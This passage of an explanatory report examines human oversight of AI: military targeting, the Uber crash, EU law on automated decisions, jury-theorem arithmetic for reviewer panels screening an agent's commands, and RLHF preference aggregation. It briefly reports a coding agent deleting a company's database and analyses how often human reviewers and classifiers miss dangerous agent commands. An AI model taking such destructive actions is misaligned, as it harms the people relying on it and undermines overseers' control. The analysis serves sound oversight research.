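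One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

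These accounts could all be partly true. Software can work as designed and still produce a wrong target from old data, and a person can make the final decision without being able to see the mistake. If the intelligence on the school was out of date, a reviewer who checked the target against the same intelligence would have found nothing wrong, however long she took. She would have needed a recent, separate source. If staff ignored warnings, the failure lay in the workflow or with the people, and more information might not have helped.

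### Rotation, practice and training

Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to protect their overseers' attention and skill. They recommend enforced breaks, shifts for long or high-stakes work, and rotation between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI. Experts would regularly work unaided, and training would teach people to notice when their own attention is failing. Managers would stop rewarding sheer output, and nobody would give an approval they benefit from. Mitchell and colleagues present these measures as proposals and call for research to evaluate them.

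Uber adopted some similar measures after the crash. It put two people in each car again and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a compulsory break after two. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. The NTSB thought these changes began to address the problem. But Uber also improved the software and, at the time of the NTSB's report, was testing only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph. A better safety record would therefore not show that the new working arrangements were responsible.

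Breaks would probably help tired people, but they can't solve the whole problem. Vasquez had been driving for only about 45 minutes, so even Uber's stricter rule would not have given her a break before the crash. Anthropic's testers were already missing about five in six dangerous commands early in a session.

Training does not seem to be enough to prevent these failures. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which doctors trained in AI literacy still followed a model's wrong advice, though untrained doctors might have done even worse. Uber's operators had at least three weeks of training, including test-track exercises with motorised dummies as pedestrians. This could teach Vasquez how to react to a pedestrian, but it could not keep her watching the road months later.

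Regular practice without AI is a sensible precaution if skills fade from lack of use. Researchers could test this by comparing two groups of doctors who use AI equally often, with only one group also practising without it. The colonoscopy studies did not make this comparison. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in more patients when they had AI, so doctors practising without it on real patients might miss some polyps that the AI would have marked. They could avoid this by practising on recorded cases, although they wouldn't get practice in moving the camera.

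Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work. An overseer who misses them would take a break, change tasks or retrain. An organisation could also use the results to check whether its other measures work. But this is a form of workplace surveillance, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could use the results to judge employees' performance. Somebody also has to review the results. Uber's spot checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of misconduct, but in the eleven months to February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules.

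## What does the law require of human oversight, and who answers when it fails?

Uber decided for itself how many operators to put in each test car and how often to check on them. European Union (EU) law is starting to limit this kind of freedom. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people that a machine makes alone. Article 14 of the AI Act will require the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them for effective human oversight. Neither article would likely cover the accident at PocketOS, because deleting a database is not a decision about a person and a general coding agent is probably not "high-risk" under the AI Act.

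### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is an example. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats this right as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. Such a decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law that provides safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

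People can therefore be involved at two points. If an employee takes a real part in the decision, Article 22 does not apply. Under the exceptions, somebody must be available afterwards if the applicant asks. Companies therefore have an obvious incentive to pay a clerk to press "confirm" and then argue that no decision is solely automated. Chiodo and colleagues cite European guidance that calls for "meaningful" oversight, and British guidance that requires the person to weigh up and interpret the machine's output before applying it.

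The CJEU dealt with a related problem involving two companies in *Case C‑634/21* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates a score of how likely someone is to repay a loan. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but, citing trade secrecy, would not disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions.

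The CJEU held that calculating the score can itself be the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. The CJEU also wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain it because it generally didn't have the information.

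MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that, after the CJEU ruled, the German court still had to establish whether the score had played a determining role, whether an exception applied, and whether SCHUFA met the other requirements. Chiodo and colleagues therefore overstate the ruling when they write that the court found SCHUFA in violation of the GDPR. The CJEU treated the score, which SCHUFA had produced automatically, as the decision itself, and did not examine how carefully the bank's staff had worked. Chiodo and colleagues also read the case as proof that a token human does not stop a decision from being automated, which is a reasonable inference but not the CJEU's own reasoning.

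Whether a score is a decision therefore depends on how somebody else uses it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the ruling rests on a factual finding about the banks. Suppose one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, while another reads their files and refuses 60. The same score could be an automated decision at the first bank but not at the second, and the court did not say what percentage would make it one. A high rate of agreement does not prove that staff are careless, as the approval figures for coding agents showed. A regulator would need to know how often staff would have reached the same answer without seeing the score.

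The European Commission has proposed moving Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups that opposes the change. EDRi reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise among the member states left this proposal out. Member states' governments agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but that position is not yet law.

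### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, biometrics and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the official text, requires the provider (usually the developer) to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves oddly and interpret its output. They must also be able to override that output, stop the system safely and stay aware of automation bias. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 does not require a person to approve each output, so a system with a person on the loop can comply.

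The organisation that uses the system, called the deployer, has duties too. It must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need, according to Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*.

Together, the two articles cover most of the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues proposed. They give overseers power over the system and enough information to understand it. They cover overseers' motives less fully, although a strict regulator could treat a bonus for fast decisions as a failure to provide "support".

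The larger weakness is that neither article sets a minimum catch rate or explicitly requires anyone to measure one. A provider might try to satisfy the point about automation bias with a warning in the manual. Chiodo and colleagues cite Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), who argue that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of automation bias. For example, a provider can improve the screen but cannot stop a hospital from doubling a radiologist's workload. Regulators could still interpret "effectively" more strictly by expecting companies to test overseers with planted errors.

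The strictest rule covers systems that identify people remotely, for instance by matching faces on camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement if they consider it disproportionate for policing, border control, migration or asylum, where a false match could lead to somebody's arrest.

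### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were generally due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them days before that date. It mainly cites late technical standards and member states' delays in setting up enforcement authorities.

| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
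| For a use listed in the Act, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Covered by EU product safety law, such as some medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| On the market before the relevant date | Only if its design changes significantly |
| On the market before the relevant date and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The exemption for existing systems could matter more than the delay. A company could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling the same model for years without meeting Article 14. It might even have a reason not to fix a confusing oversight screen, if regulators would treat the redesign as a significant change.

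The amendment also relaxed a duty that already applied, which required companies to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. Companies must now take measures to support AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Training seems to do little to protect people from wrong advice, so this change probably reduces safety less than the delay does.

On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to his office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Governments would still have to agree on what counts as control, since a clerk who confirms every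 score an AI system produces has only formal control.

### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green, who ran the risk-score experiments with Yiling Chen, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. He also argues that the policies help to legitimise flawed algorithms, because an agency can answer its critics by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. If harm follows, the agency and the vendor can blame that official.

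The experiments on reviewers support the first part of this argument, at least for catching errors. The second part is harder to test, because somebody would have to show that an agency would have rejected an algorithm if it could not have promised oversight. To see the danger, suppose officials working without an algorithm make 700 wrong decisions a year. An algorithm would make 1,000, and officials reviewing its decisions would correct 200 of those errors, leaving 800. The reviewers are useful, but if the agency adopted the algorithm only because it could promise a review, that promise led to 100 more wrong decisions a year.

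Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all, and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. For example, a court that wanted to use risk scores would have to test how well its judges recognise a bad score.

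Defenders of oversight duties can reply that people do more than catch errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list other roles, such as protecting the dignity of the person affected or slowing a process down. A loan applicant may value the chance to explain herself to somebody even if doing so doesn't make the decision more accurate. This is a good reason to keep a human overseer involved, but only if the overseer has time to listen and the authority to change the result.

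Another reply is that better design can make people better overseers. Chiodo and colleagues want regulators to recommend that overseers get at least a real choice at the end of the process, and preferably repeated interaction with the system. A scoring program might prompt the lender to say whether an applicant's postcode is relevant, or what to use in place of a missing credit history. The lender could then object to an improper factor before it affected the score. But lenders could answer these questions without thinking, as easily as they accept a score. He and colleagues also found that more involvement did not reliably improve results, so Green could fairly ask for evidence for this reply too.

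The two sides agree more than they seem to, since Green would allow human oversight that evidence supports, and Article 14 requires providers to make oversight possible instead of assuming that it is. They mainly disagree about whether somebody has to prove that oversight works before the system goes into use. Green would require that proof, which seems right for decisions about bail or benefits, where a mistake can do serious harm before anyone notices a pattern. But testing takes time, the results can go out of date when the agency updates the algorithm, and a private bank would not need public approval.

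### The moral crumple zone

Green's official ends up in what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how people can take the blame for an automated system over which they had only limited control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

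Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the Uber crash, fits this description only partly. She alone faced criminal charges for a crash that Uber's decisions had made more likely, but she had real control over the car. Chiodo and colleagues allow for such cases. They would hold a human liable only if that person was malicious or seriously negligent, and even then they expect designers to have built in safeguards against such behaviour.

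Telling people in advance that they will answer for their mistakes can make them more careful, but the evidence is mixed. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that participants made fewer automation-bias errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. In an earlier experiment with professional pilots, reported in *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, though they may have been more careful people to begin with. Perhaps the extra accountability added little because pilots expect to answer for their mistakes anyway.

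Holding a person accountable can direct her attention, but it cannot give her information, time or power she lacks. An engineer who will have to answer for a deletion, but can't tell from the prompt whether the database is live, may start refusing every command she doesn't recognise. Naming her as the responsible person is most likely to make her more careful if she could prevent the harm and her employer judges her on errors, not speed.

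Making an overseer liable can also make her employer less careful. Suppose a second operator would cost a company $60,000 a year and prevent $100,000 of expected damage. If the company has to pay for all the damage, hiring the second operator saves it money. If half of the liability falls on the first operator, the hire would reduce the company's expected liability by only $50,000, so the company has no financial reason to make it. The law can avoid this by holding the overseer responsible for her own negligence without reducing what the company owes.

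### Does a more explainable system make blame harder to assign?

To divide responsibility fairly, a court needs to know who caused the harm. Chiodo and colleagues argue that this is hardest to establish in the arrangements that reveal most about how a system reached its result. A lender who receives a finished score and decides whether to use it has a clear role but learns little about the score. If the program asks her twenty questions along the way, the questions and answers show much more of what went into the result. But her answers also change what the program does next, and its questions change how she sees the applicant, so if the program wrongly rejects the applicant, it may be impossible to say which step caused the error.

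Chiodo and colleagues call this conflict unavoidable and doubt that logs would settle it, but good records would settle part of it. If the company keeps the exact version of the program, its inputs and any random choices it made, an investigator can change one of the lender's answers and run the program again. Suppose the lender told the program that the postcode mattered. If the program still rejects the applicant when that answer is changed to "no" and everything else stays the same, the answer probably did not cause the rejection. But the new answer may lead the program to ask a question that the lender never saw. She can only guess how she would have replied, and she may have a reason to guess in her own favour.

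Responsibility in simpler arrangements is also less clear than it looks. A log may show that an engineer clicked "allow" without showing whether she had any reason to refuse. To judge her fairly, an investigator would need to know what was on her screen, how long she had and what else she could have chosen. If the company records only the click, investigators will have good evidence of what the engineer did but very little of any fault by the company. Repeated interaction would therefore remove less clarity than Chiodo and colleagues expect, because some of it was already missing.

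Courts can sometimes assign liability without identifying the exact cause. Chiodo and colleagues point to British workers who developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. A single fibre can trigger the disease, so nobody could prove whose asbestos had caused it. The courts allowed claims against any employer that had "materially increased the risk", and sometimes made each one pay in proportion to how long it had exposed the worker. The Compensation Act 2006 then let workers recover the full amount from one employer, which could seek contributions from the others.

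Applied to AI, this principle would make a company share liability if poor training, overwork or biased data had materially increased the risk of harm. The company could then no longer avoid paying by blaming the operator. Dividing the damages would be difficult, because there is no equivalent of years of exposure for comparing a bad warning screen with an inattentive operator. For some failures, an experiment could provide a rough measure. If reviewers miss 60% of planted errors with the company's screen and 30% with a better one it could have used, a court might attribute about half of the missed errors to the screen.

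## When do many judges do better than one?

The AI Act requires two people to confirm a face match separately, on the assumption that a second judge makes a mistake less likely. How much the second judge helps depends on how often each person is right, how the organisation combines their answers, and whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for asking more people is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two answers, one of them correct. Condorcet assumed that every member has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above 50%, and that members err independently, so learning that one was wrong gives no clue about the others. Under these assumptions, larger groups are more likely to be right (comparing odd sizes, to avoid ties), and the chance approaches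 100% as the group grows.

Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. Three judges are all right 34.3% of the time (0.7³), and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With eleven judges, the majority is right about 92% of the time.

If each judge is right only 30% of the time, the same arithmetic makes the group worse than a single judge. A majority vote among three judges is right 21.6% of the time, and among eleven only about 8%.

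Real groups remain fallible, however large they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a person who is right about most questions may still usually be wrong about deceptive ones, such as a trial in which a witness lies convincingly. Adding jurors to that trial makes the wrong verdict more likely. As a group of equally able members grows, its accuracy approaches the share of questions on which a member is more likely to be right than wrong.

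In a browser game about approving an AI agent's commands, the average player caught about two-thirds of the threats, according to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. But 64.7% of players approved "npm run analyze", a familiar-looking command that in this case sent data to an outside server. A majority vote of 101 random players would almost certainly have approved it too. About a third of the game's commands were threats and players were racing a clock, so the rates don't carry over to ordinary work.

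When judges differ in ability, a majority can also do worse than the best judge alone. If one judge is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, a majority of the three is right only 79% of the time, because the weaker judges sometimes outvote the best one. The theorem also requires a correct answer that exists before anyone votes. It cannot show that a large crowd will choose the right balance of risk between a driverless car's passengers and pedestrians, unless there is a fact about which balance is right.

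### Majority or veto?

Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, far below the 50% accuracy that each judge must exceed for a majority vote to help under Condorcet's jury theorem. A majority vote among such reviewers would catch fewer dangerous commands than one reviewer alone. Letting any one reviewer block a command would catch more, but it would also stop more harmless commands.

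In the table, each reviewer catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, wrongly stops 3% of harmless ones, and errs independently of the others. The 3% and the independence are assumptions, because Anthropic published no figure for either.

| Rule | Dangerous commands stopped | Harmless commands stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 13.6% | 3% |
| Majority of three | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Veto by any of three | 35.5% | 8.7% |
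| Veto by any of ten | 76.8% | 26.3% |
| Any two objections out of ten | 40.3% | 3.5% |

A dangerous command gets past the ten-person veto only if all ten reviewers miss it, which happens 23% of the time (0.864¹⁰). But a single objection also blocks a harmless command, so the veto stops more than a quarter of those. Requiring two objections loses almost half of the catches but removes most of the false alarms. Compared with a single reviewer, the two-objection rule catches nearly three times as many dangerous commands, with hardly any more false alarms.

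Ten reviewers also cost ten times as much as one. With the costs used for the deferral rule, an action with a 9% chance of harm would cost about $50 on average under the ten-person veto, more than the $36 for blocking it. If a wrongful stop cost $100 instead of $40, the panel would be the cheapest choice, at about $65 compared with $82 for one reviewer and $91 for blocking.

These averages don't show that one person who refuses everything can halt the work under a veto rule, though not under a majority vote. The arithmetic also assumes that reviewers read just as carefully when they know nine colleagues will look at the same command, and they may not.

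### When judges make the same mistakes

Keeping reviewers apart stops them from copying one another, but it does not make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists common causes that can sway separate voters the same way, such as shared evidence, shared concepts and even a noisy room. For example, ten engineers who see the same uninformative prompt are all missing the same fact.

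Statisticians measure the loss with an *effective number* of judges. Let *n* be the number of judges and *ρ* the average correlation between their errors, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they always coincide. When *n* judges' errors are averaged, correlation makes the variance of that average 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ* times as large as it would be with independent errors. The group is therefore worth only this many independent judges:

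**n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)**

At a correlation of 0.1, 100 people are worth about nine independent ones, and 1,000 are worth just under ten. Adding more people can never raise this above ten, because the formula's upper limit is 1/*ρ*. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula describes the averaging of errors and is exact only if every judge's errors have the same variance. It does not directly give the accuracy of a majority vote or the catch rate of a veto.

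A veto catches fewer dangerous commands when reviewers tend to miss the same ones. Suppose half of the dangerous commands look suspicious, and each reviewer catches 25% of them. The other half look routine, and each reviewer catches 2.2%. Each reviewer catches 13.6% on average, but a ten-person veto catches 94% of the suspicious commands and only 20% of the routine ones, or 57% overall. If each reviewer had the same 13.6% chance of catching every command, the veto would catch 77%.

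Anthropic's testers and its classifier also made some of the same errors. If their errors had been unrelated, the testers would have refused about 16 of the dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, instead of six. The correlation between their errors works out to only about 0.09, but it was enough to eliminate more than half of the additional refusals expected from independent human review.

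AI judges' errors can be much more strongly correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, making the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. In a simulation where the models had the same individual error rates but made errors independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong on about one item in eleven.

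Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as correct and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. But AI panels have also struggled on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

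A panel of judges can do better than any of its members even when their errors overlap. *SynthAVE* (2026) found this with 21 combinations of models and prompts that judged labels for products in online shops, although the 21 were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 between families, so adding a different family helped more than adding another prompt. Using more accurate models may not reduce the overlap, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they had more errors in common.

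People share errors too. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) combined individual cancer diagnoses into simulated committees. Without AI help, average accuracy was 67.8% for individuals and 70.5% for committees, which would have reached 75.6% if errors had been independent. Participants who used AI during the task made more varied errors and gained more from voting, even though they shared an AI adviser.

Agreement is more convincing when it comes from people who usually disagree, which is also the idea behind bridging algorithms.

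### Finding the reliable judges without an answer key

An organisation that knew how reliable each judge was could give the better ones more weight. In the group with one 90% judge and two 60% judges, if the votes are independent, the best weighting lets the 90% judge decide every time, which raises the group's accuracy from 79% to 90%. But measuring the judges' reliability requires correct answers, which nobody may know.

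In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates the answers and the judges' reliability together. Applied to a set of commands that several reviewers have labelled, it works as follows:

1. Take the majority label for each command as a provisional answer.
2. Compare each reviewer's labels with the provisional answers, and estimate her catch rate and false alarm rate. Estimate how common harmful commands are as well.
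3. Use these rates to recalculate the chance that each command is harmful, so that a more reliable reviewer's label counts for more.
4. Treat the new chances as the provisional answers, and repeat until the estimates stop changing.

An analyst can estimate how reliable reviewers are from their labels alone, using how often they agree. Suppose reviewers A, B and C are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, on harmful and harmless commands alike. If their errors are independent, A and B will agree on 74% of commands, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Only one set of better-than-chance accuracies produces those three figures, so an analyst who sees only the agreement rates can work back to 90%, 80% and 70%.

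The calculation goes wrong when reviewers share errors. Suppose B and C learned the job from the same misleading manual and now agree on 80% of commands, although each is right as often as before. The calculation would then rate B at 97%, C at 82% and A, who is actually the best of the three, at 75%. It treats the agreement between B and C as evidence that they are accurate, so it marks A down for disagreeing with them.

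When judges share a mistake, their labels may not reveal it. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) explains that checking whether AI judges agree cannot detect an error they share consistently, because it produces no contradiction between them. In Kohli's experiment, even with access to the correct answers, weighted voting and Dawid and Skene's method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

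The method can also go wrong when dangers are rare. If most reviewers miss a dangerous command, the method starts by treating it as safe and may lower its rating of the one reviewer who objected. An organisation can reduce this risk by including some commands whose correct label it already knows, as in tests with planted errors.

### Why mixed groups of doctors and AI did better

Doctors and AI models might help each other if they fail on different cases. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, using 2,133 written case descriptions from an online platform for medical professionals. Physicians had already entered 40,762 answers, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. The researchers gave the same descriptions to five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most probable diagnoses.

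They then assembled groups on a computer. Software first matched different names for the same disease. Each diagnosis earned one point for first place on a member's list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. The researchers multiplied these points by a weight based on that member's past accuracy, and the diagnoses with the most points formed the group's list. They set the weights on one-fifth of the cases and tested the groups on the rest, to avoid overstating the method's accuracy.

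Adding a model improved the results of single physicians and physician groups, and adding a physician improved every model's results. Adding the best model to a group helped more than adding another physician. Even the weakest model, which did worse than the average physician, usually helped slightly.

The published overlap figures set an upper limit on these gains. A single physician listed the correct diagnosis in 51% of cases, the best model in 66%, and a group of five physicians in 78%. The single physician, the best model or both listed it in about 76% of cases, so adding the physician could raise the model's rate by at most ten percentage points. Adding the model to the five physicians could raise their rate by at most about seven points, to 85%. A combined list could fall short of these limits if wrong diagnoses pushed the right one out of the top five.

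The gains came from group members making different errors. When a model missed the correct diagnosis, a single physician still listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases, depending on the model. Models agreed with one another more than with physicians, especially when both were wrong. There are also tens of thousands of possible disorders, so wrong answers tend to differ. If two members of a five-member group name the correct disease and the other three each name a different wrong one, the correct disease can still rank first.

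That advantage largely disappears when the only choices are "allow" and "refuse", because everyone who misjudges a command gives the same wrong answer. The study is therefore better evidence for using mixed groups in open-ended diagnosis than for using mixed panels to approve an agent's actions.

It also doesn't show whether such groups would help in a hospital. No physician saw a model's suggestions, no group discussed a case and nobody treated a patient. Editors had selected the cases partly for their educational value, and Zöller and colleagues think the gains are probably an upper limit on what clinics could expect. They did not examine whether the diagnoses would lead to better treatment or whether the method was fair to different groups of patients. Current models are also far stronger than those in the study, so they might leave physicians fewer mistakes to correct.

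A hospital would also have to decide how to use the combined list. If it showed the list to a physician as advice, her final decision would no longer be independent of the AI, and she might repeat its mistakes.

### Independent answers instead of advice

One way to preserve independence is to have a person and an AI system answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen either answer decides. This gives the same result as a majority vote of two people and the AI, but the second person works only when the first two answers differ. If the people are right 70% of the time, the AI 80%, and their errors are independent, the procedure is right 82.6% of the time.

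Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared the separate procedure with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's answer before deciding. They used over 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes, and simulated the separate procedure from answers people had given without AI. It was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The second person had to step in for 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

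The improvement came from cases where the AI was right and the first person was wrong. People who saw the AI's correct answer after forming a different one switched to it only 34% of the time, whereas an independent second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the separate procedure was about 12 percentage points less accurate than advice. It was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. By these figures, its advantage would disappear if accepting a wrong AI answer were roughly three times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

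The procedure would also be a poor way to screen dangerous commands when people are much worse than the machine at catching them. Suppose Anthropic's classifier, which blocked 89% of them, and two reviewers who each catch 13.6% decided by majority vote. If their errors were independent, the group would stop only about 23% of the dangerous commands, because the reviewers would usually outvote the classifier when it was right.

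## What can a crowd contribute before a system is released?

Before release, nobody is waiting for an answer, so a developer can collect judgements from thousands of people and take weeks to combine them. At this stage, crowds compare answers to provide training data, try to make the model misbehave, and help decide what rules it should follow. The calculations about majorities and vetoes were based on the assumption that a command was either harmful or harmless, whoever looked at it. But people who compare answers or vote on rules often disagree because they want different things.

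### From comparisons to a reward score

It is hard to write down everything that makes an answer good, but fairly easy to say which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots, relies on this. Raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a *reward model*, a program that scores answers. The developer then trains the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model can score answers that no rater has seen, a few hundred people can influence millions of conversations.

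The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which is much older than chatbots. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two answers, the chance that a rater prefers A is:

**1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))**

A user might delete a folder labelled "old" to save space and then ask whether that was sensible. Answer A congratulates her, while answer B tells her to check that the folder didn't contain tax records. If 70 of 100 raters prefer B, the best-fitting scores put B about 0.85 above A, because the formula gives 70% for a gap of that size. Only the gap matters, so the scores could be 0 and 0.85 or 5 and 5.85.

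The developer finds the scores by minimising the total penalty over all the comparisons. The penalty for one comparison is log(1 + e^−gap), where the gap is the preferred answer's score minus the other's. The total is smallest when B's score is 0.85 higher than A's, at which point each of the 70 raters who chose B adds 0.36 and each of the 30 who chose A adds 1.20.

Training on these scores can exaggerate the raters' preference. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes an idealised version in which the new chance of an answer is proportional to its old chance multiplied by e^(β × score), where β measures how strongly the training favours high scores. If the original model gave A and B equally often, a β of 1 would make it give B 70% of the time, which matches the raters. At a β of 3 it would give B 93% of the time, and at 5 almost 99%.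 This is welcome here because B is the safer answer, but training would suppress A just as much if the 30% of raters who preferred it had been right.

### What averaging does to a minority

With more than two answers, even the majority's favourite can lose. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, mention somebody who tells a chatbot that she is struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on religious faith and others a secular one. Add a bland third reply that mentions neither, and let 100 imaginary raters rank them:

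| Raters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | Secular | Bland | Religious |
| 40 | Religious | Bland | Secular |
| 9 | Bland | Religious | Secular |

Halpern and colleagues present a proof that, with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer, the Bradley–Terry method ranks answers by their *Borda score*. This is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers the answer to a randomly chosen alternative. Here the bland reply gets 54.5%, the secular one 51% and the religious one 44.5%. Training would therefore favour the bland reply, even though 51 of the 100 raters prefer the secular one to it.

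Many developers first replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice. The secular reply would then win both of its comparisons and rank first, so a step that looks like tidying the data would change the winner. The religious reply ranks last with or without this step, although 40% of the raters put it first.

A method that favours broadly acceptable answers has some safety benefit because it marks down replies that a large group strongly dislikes, but it protects small groups much less well. If five raters in 100 recognise a phrase as a slur and the rest think it harmless, the five hardly affect the score. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) modelled how different groups of raters decide what is unsafe, and found that most demographic groups had rules that flagged material the majority had labelled safe. A model trained on the majority's labels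 would not learn those rules. Reward models may also absorb raters' prejudices. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that reward models matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and could systematically reward harmful stereotypes.

One remedy is to learn a separate reward for each group. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) tested this in a controlled setting in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*. Overall accuracy in matching people's preferences rose from 46.9% to 67.9%, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. Their data had no noise, which real ratings always have.

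With real raters, a developer may not know what the groups are. A 70–30 split could mean that 70 people firmly prefer A and 30 firmly prefer B, or that all 100 people are unsure and choose A seven times in ten. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that a developer cannot identify the different types of rater from two-way comparisons alone and needs rankings of at least three answers. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that comparisons also don't record why a rater chose an answer, how strongly she preferred it, or whether she was thinking of her own taste or the public good. A mild liking for a friendlier tone counts as much as the wish to avoid a dangerous instruction. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) calls the person whose preferences best fit everybody's choices a "mythical user".

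Raters can also choose only from the answers they are shown. Zhang and colleagues had the polling company YouGov recruit 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and picked one of four replies to each. The researchers had written or selected three of the four to express different values. People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. The models' English replies clustered so tightly around secular values and self-expression that they matched only 41% of people's preferences.

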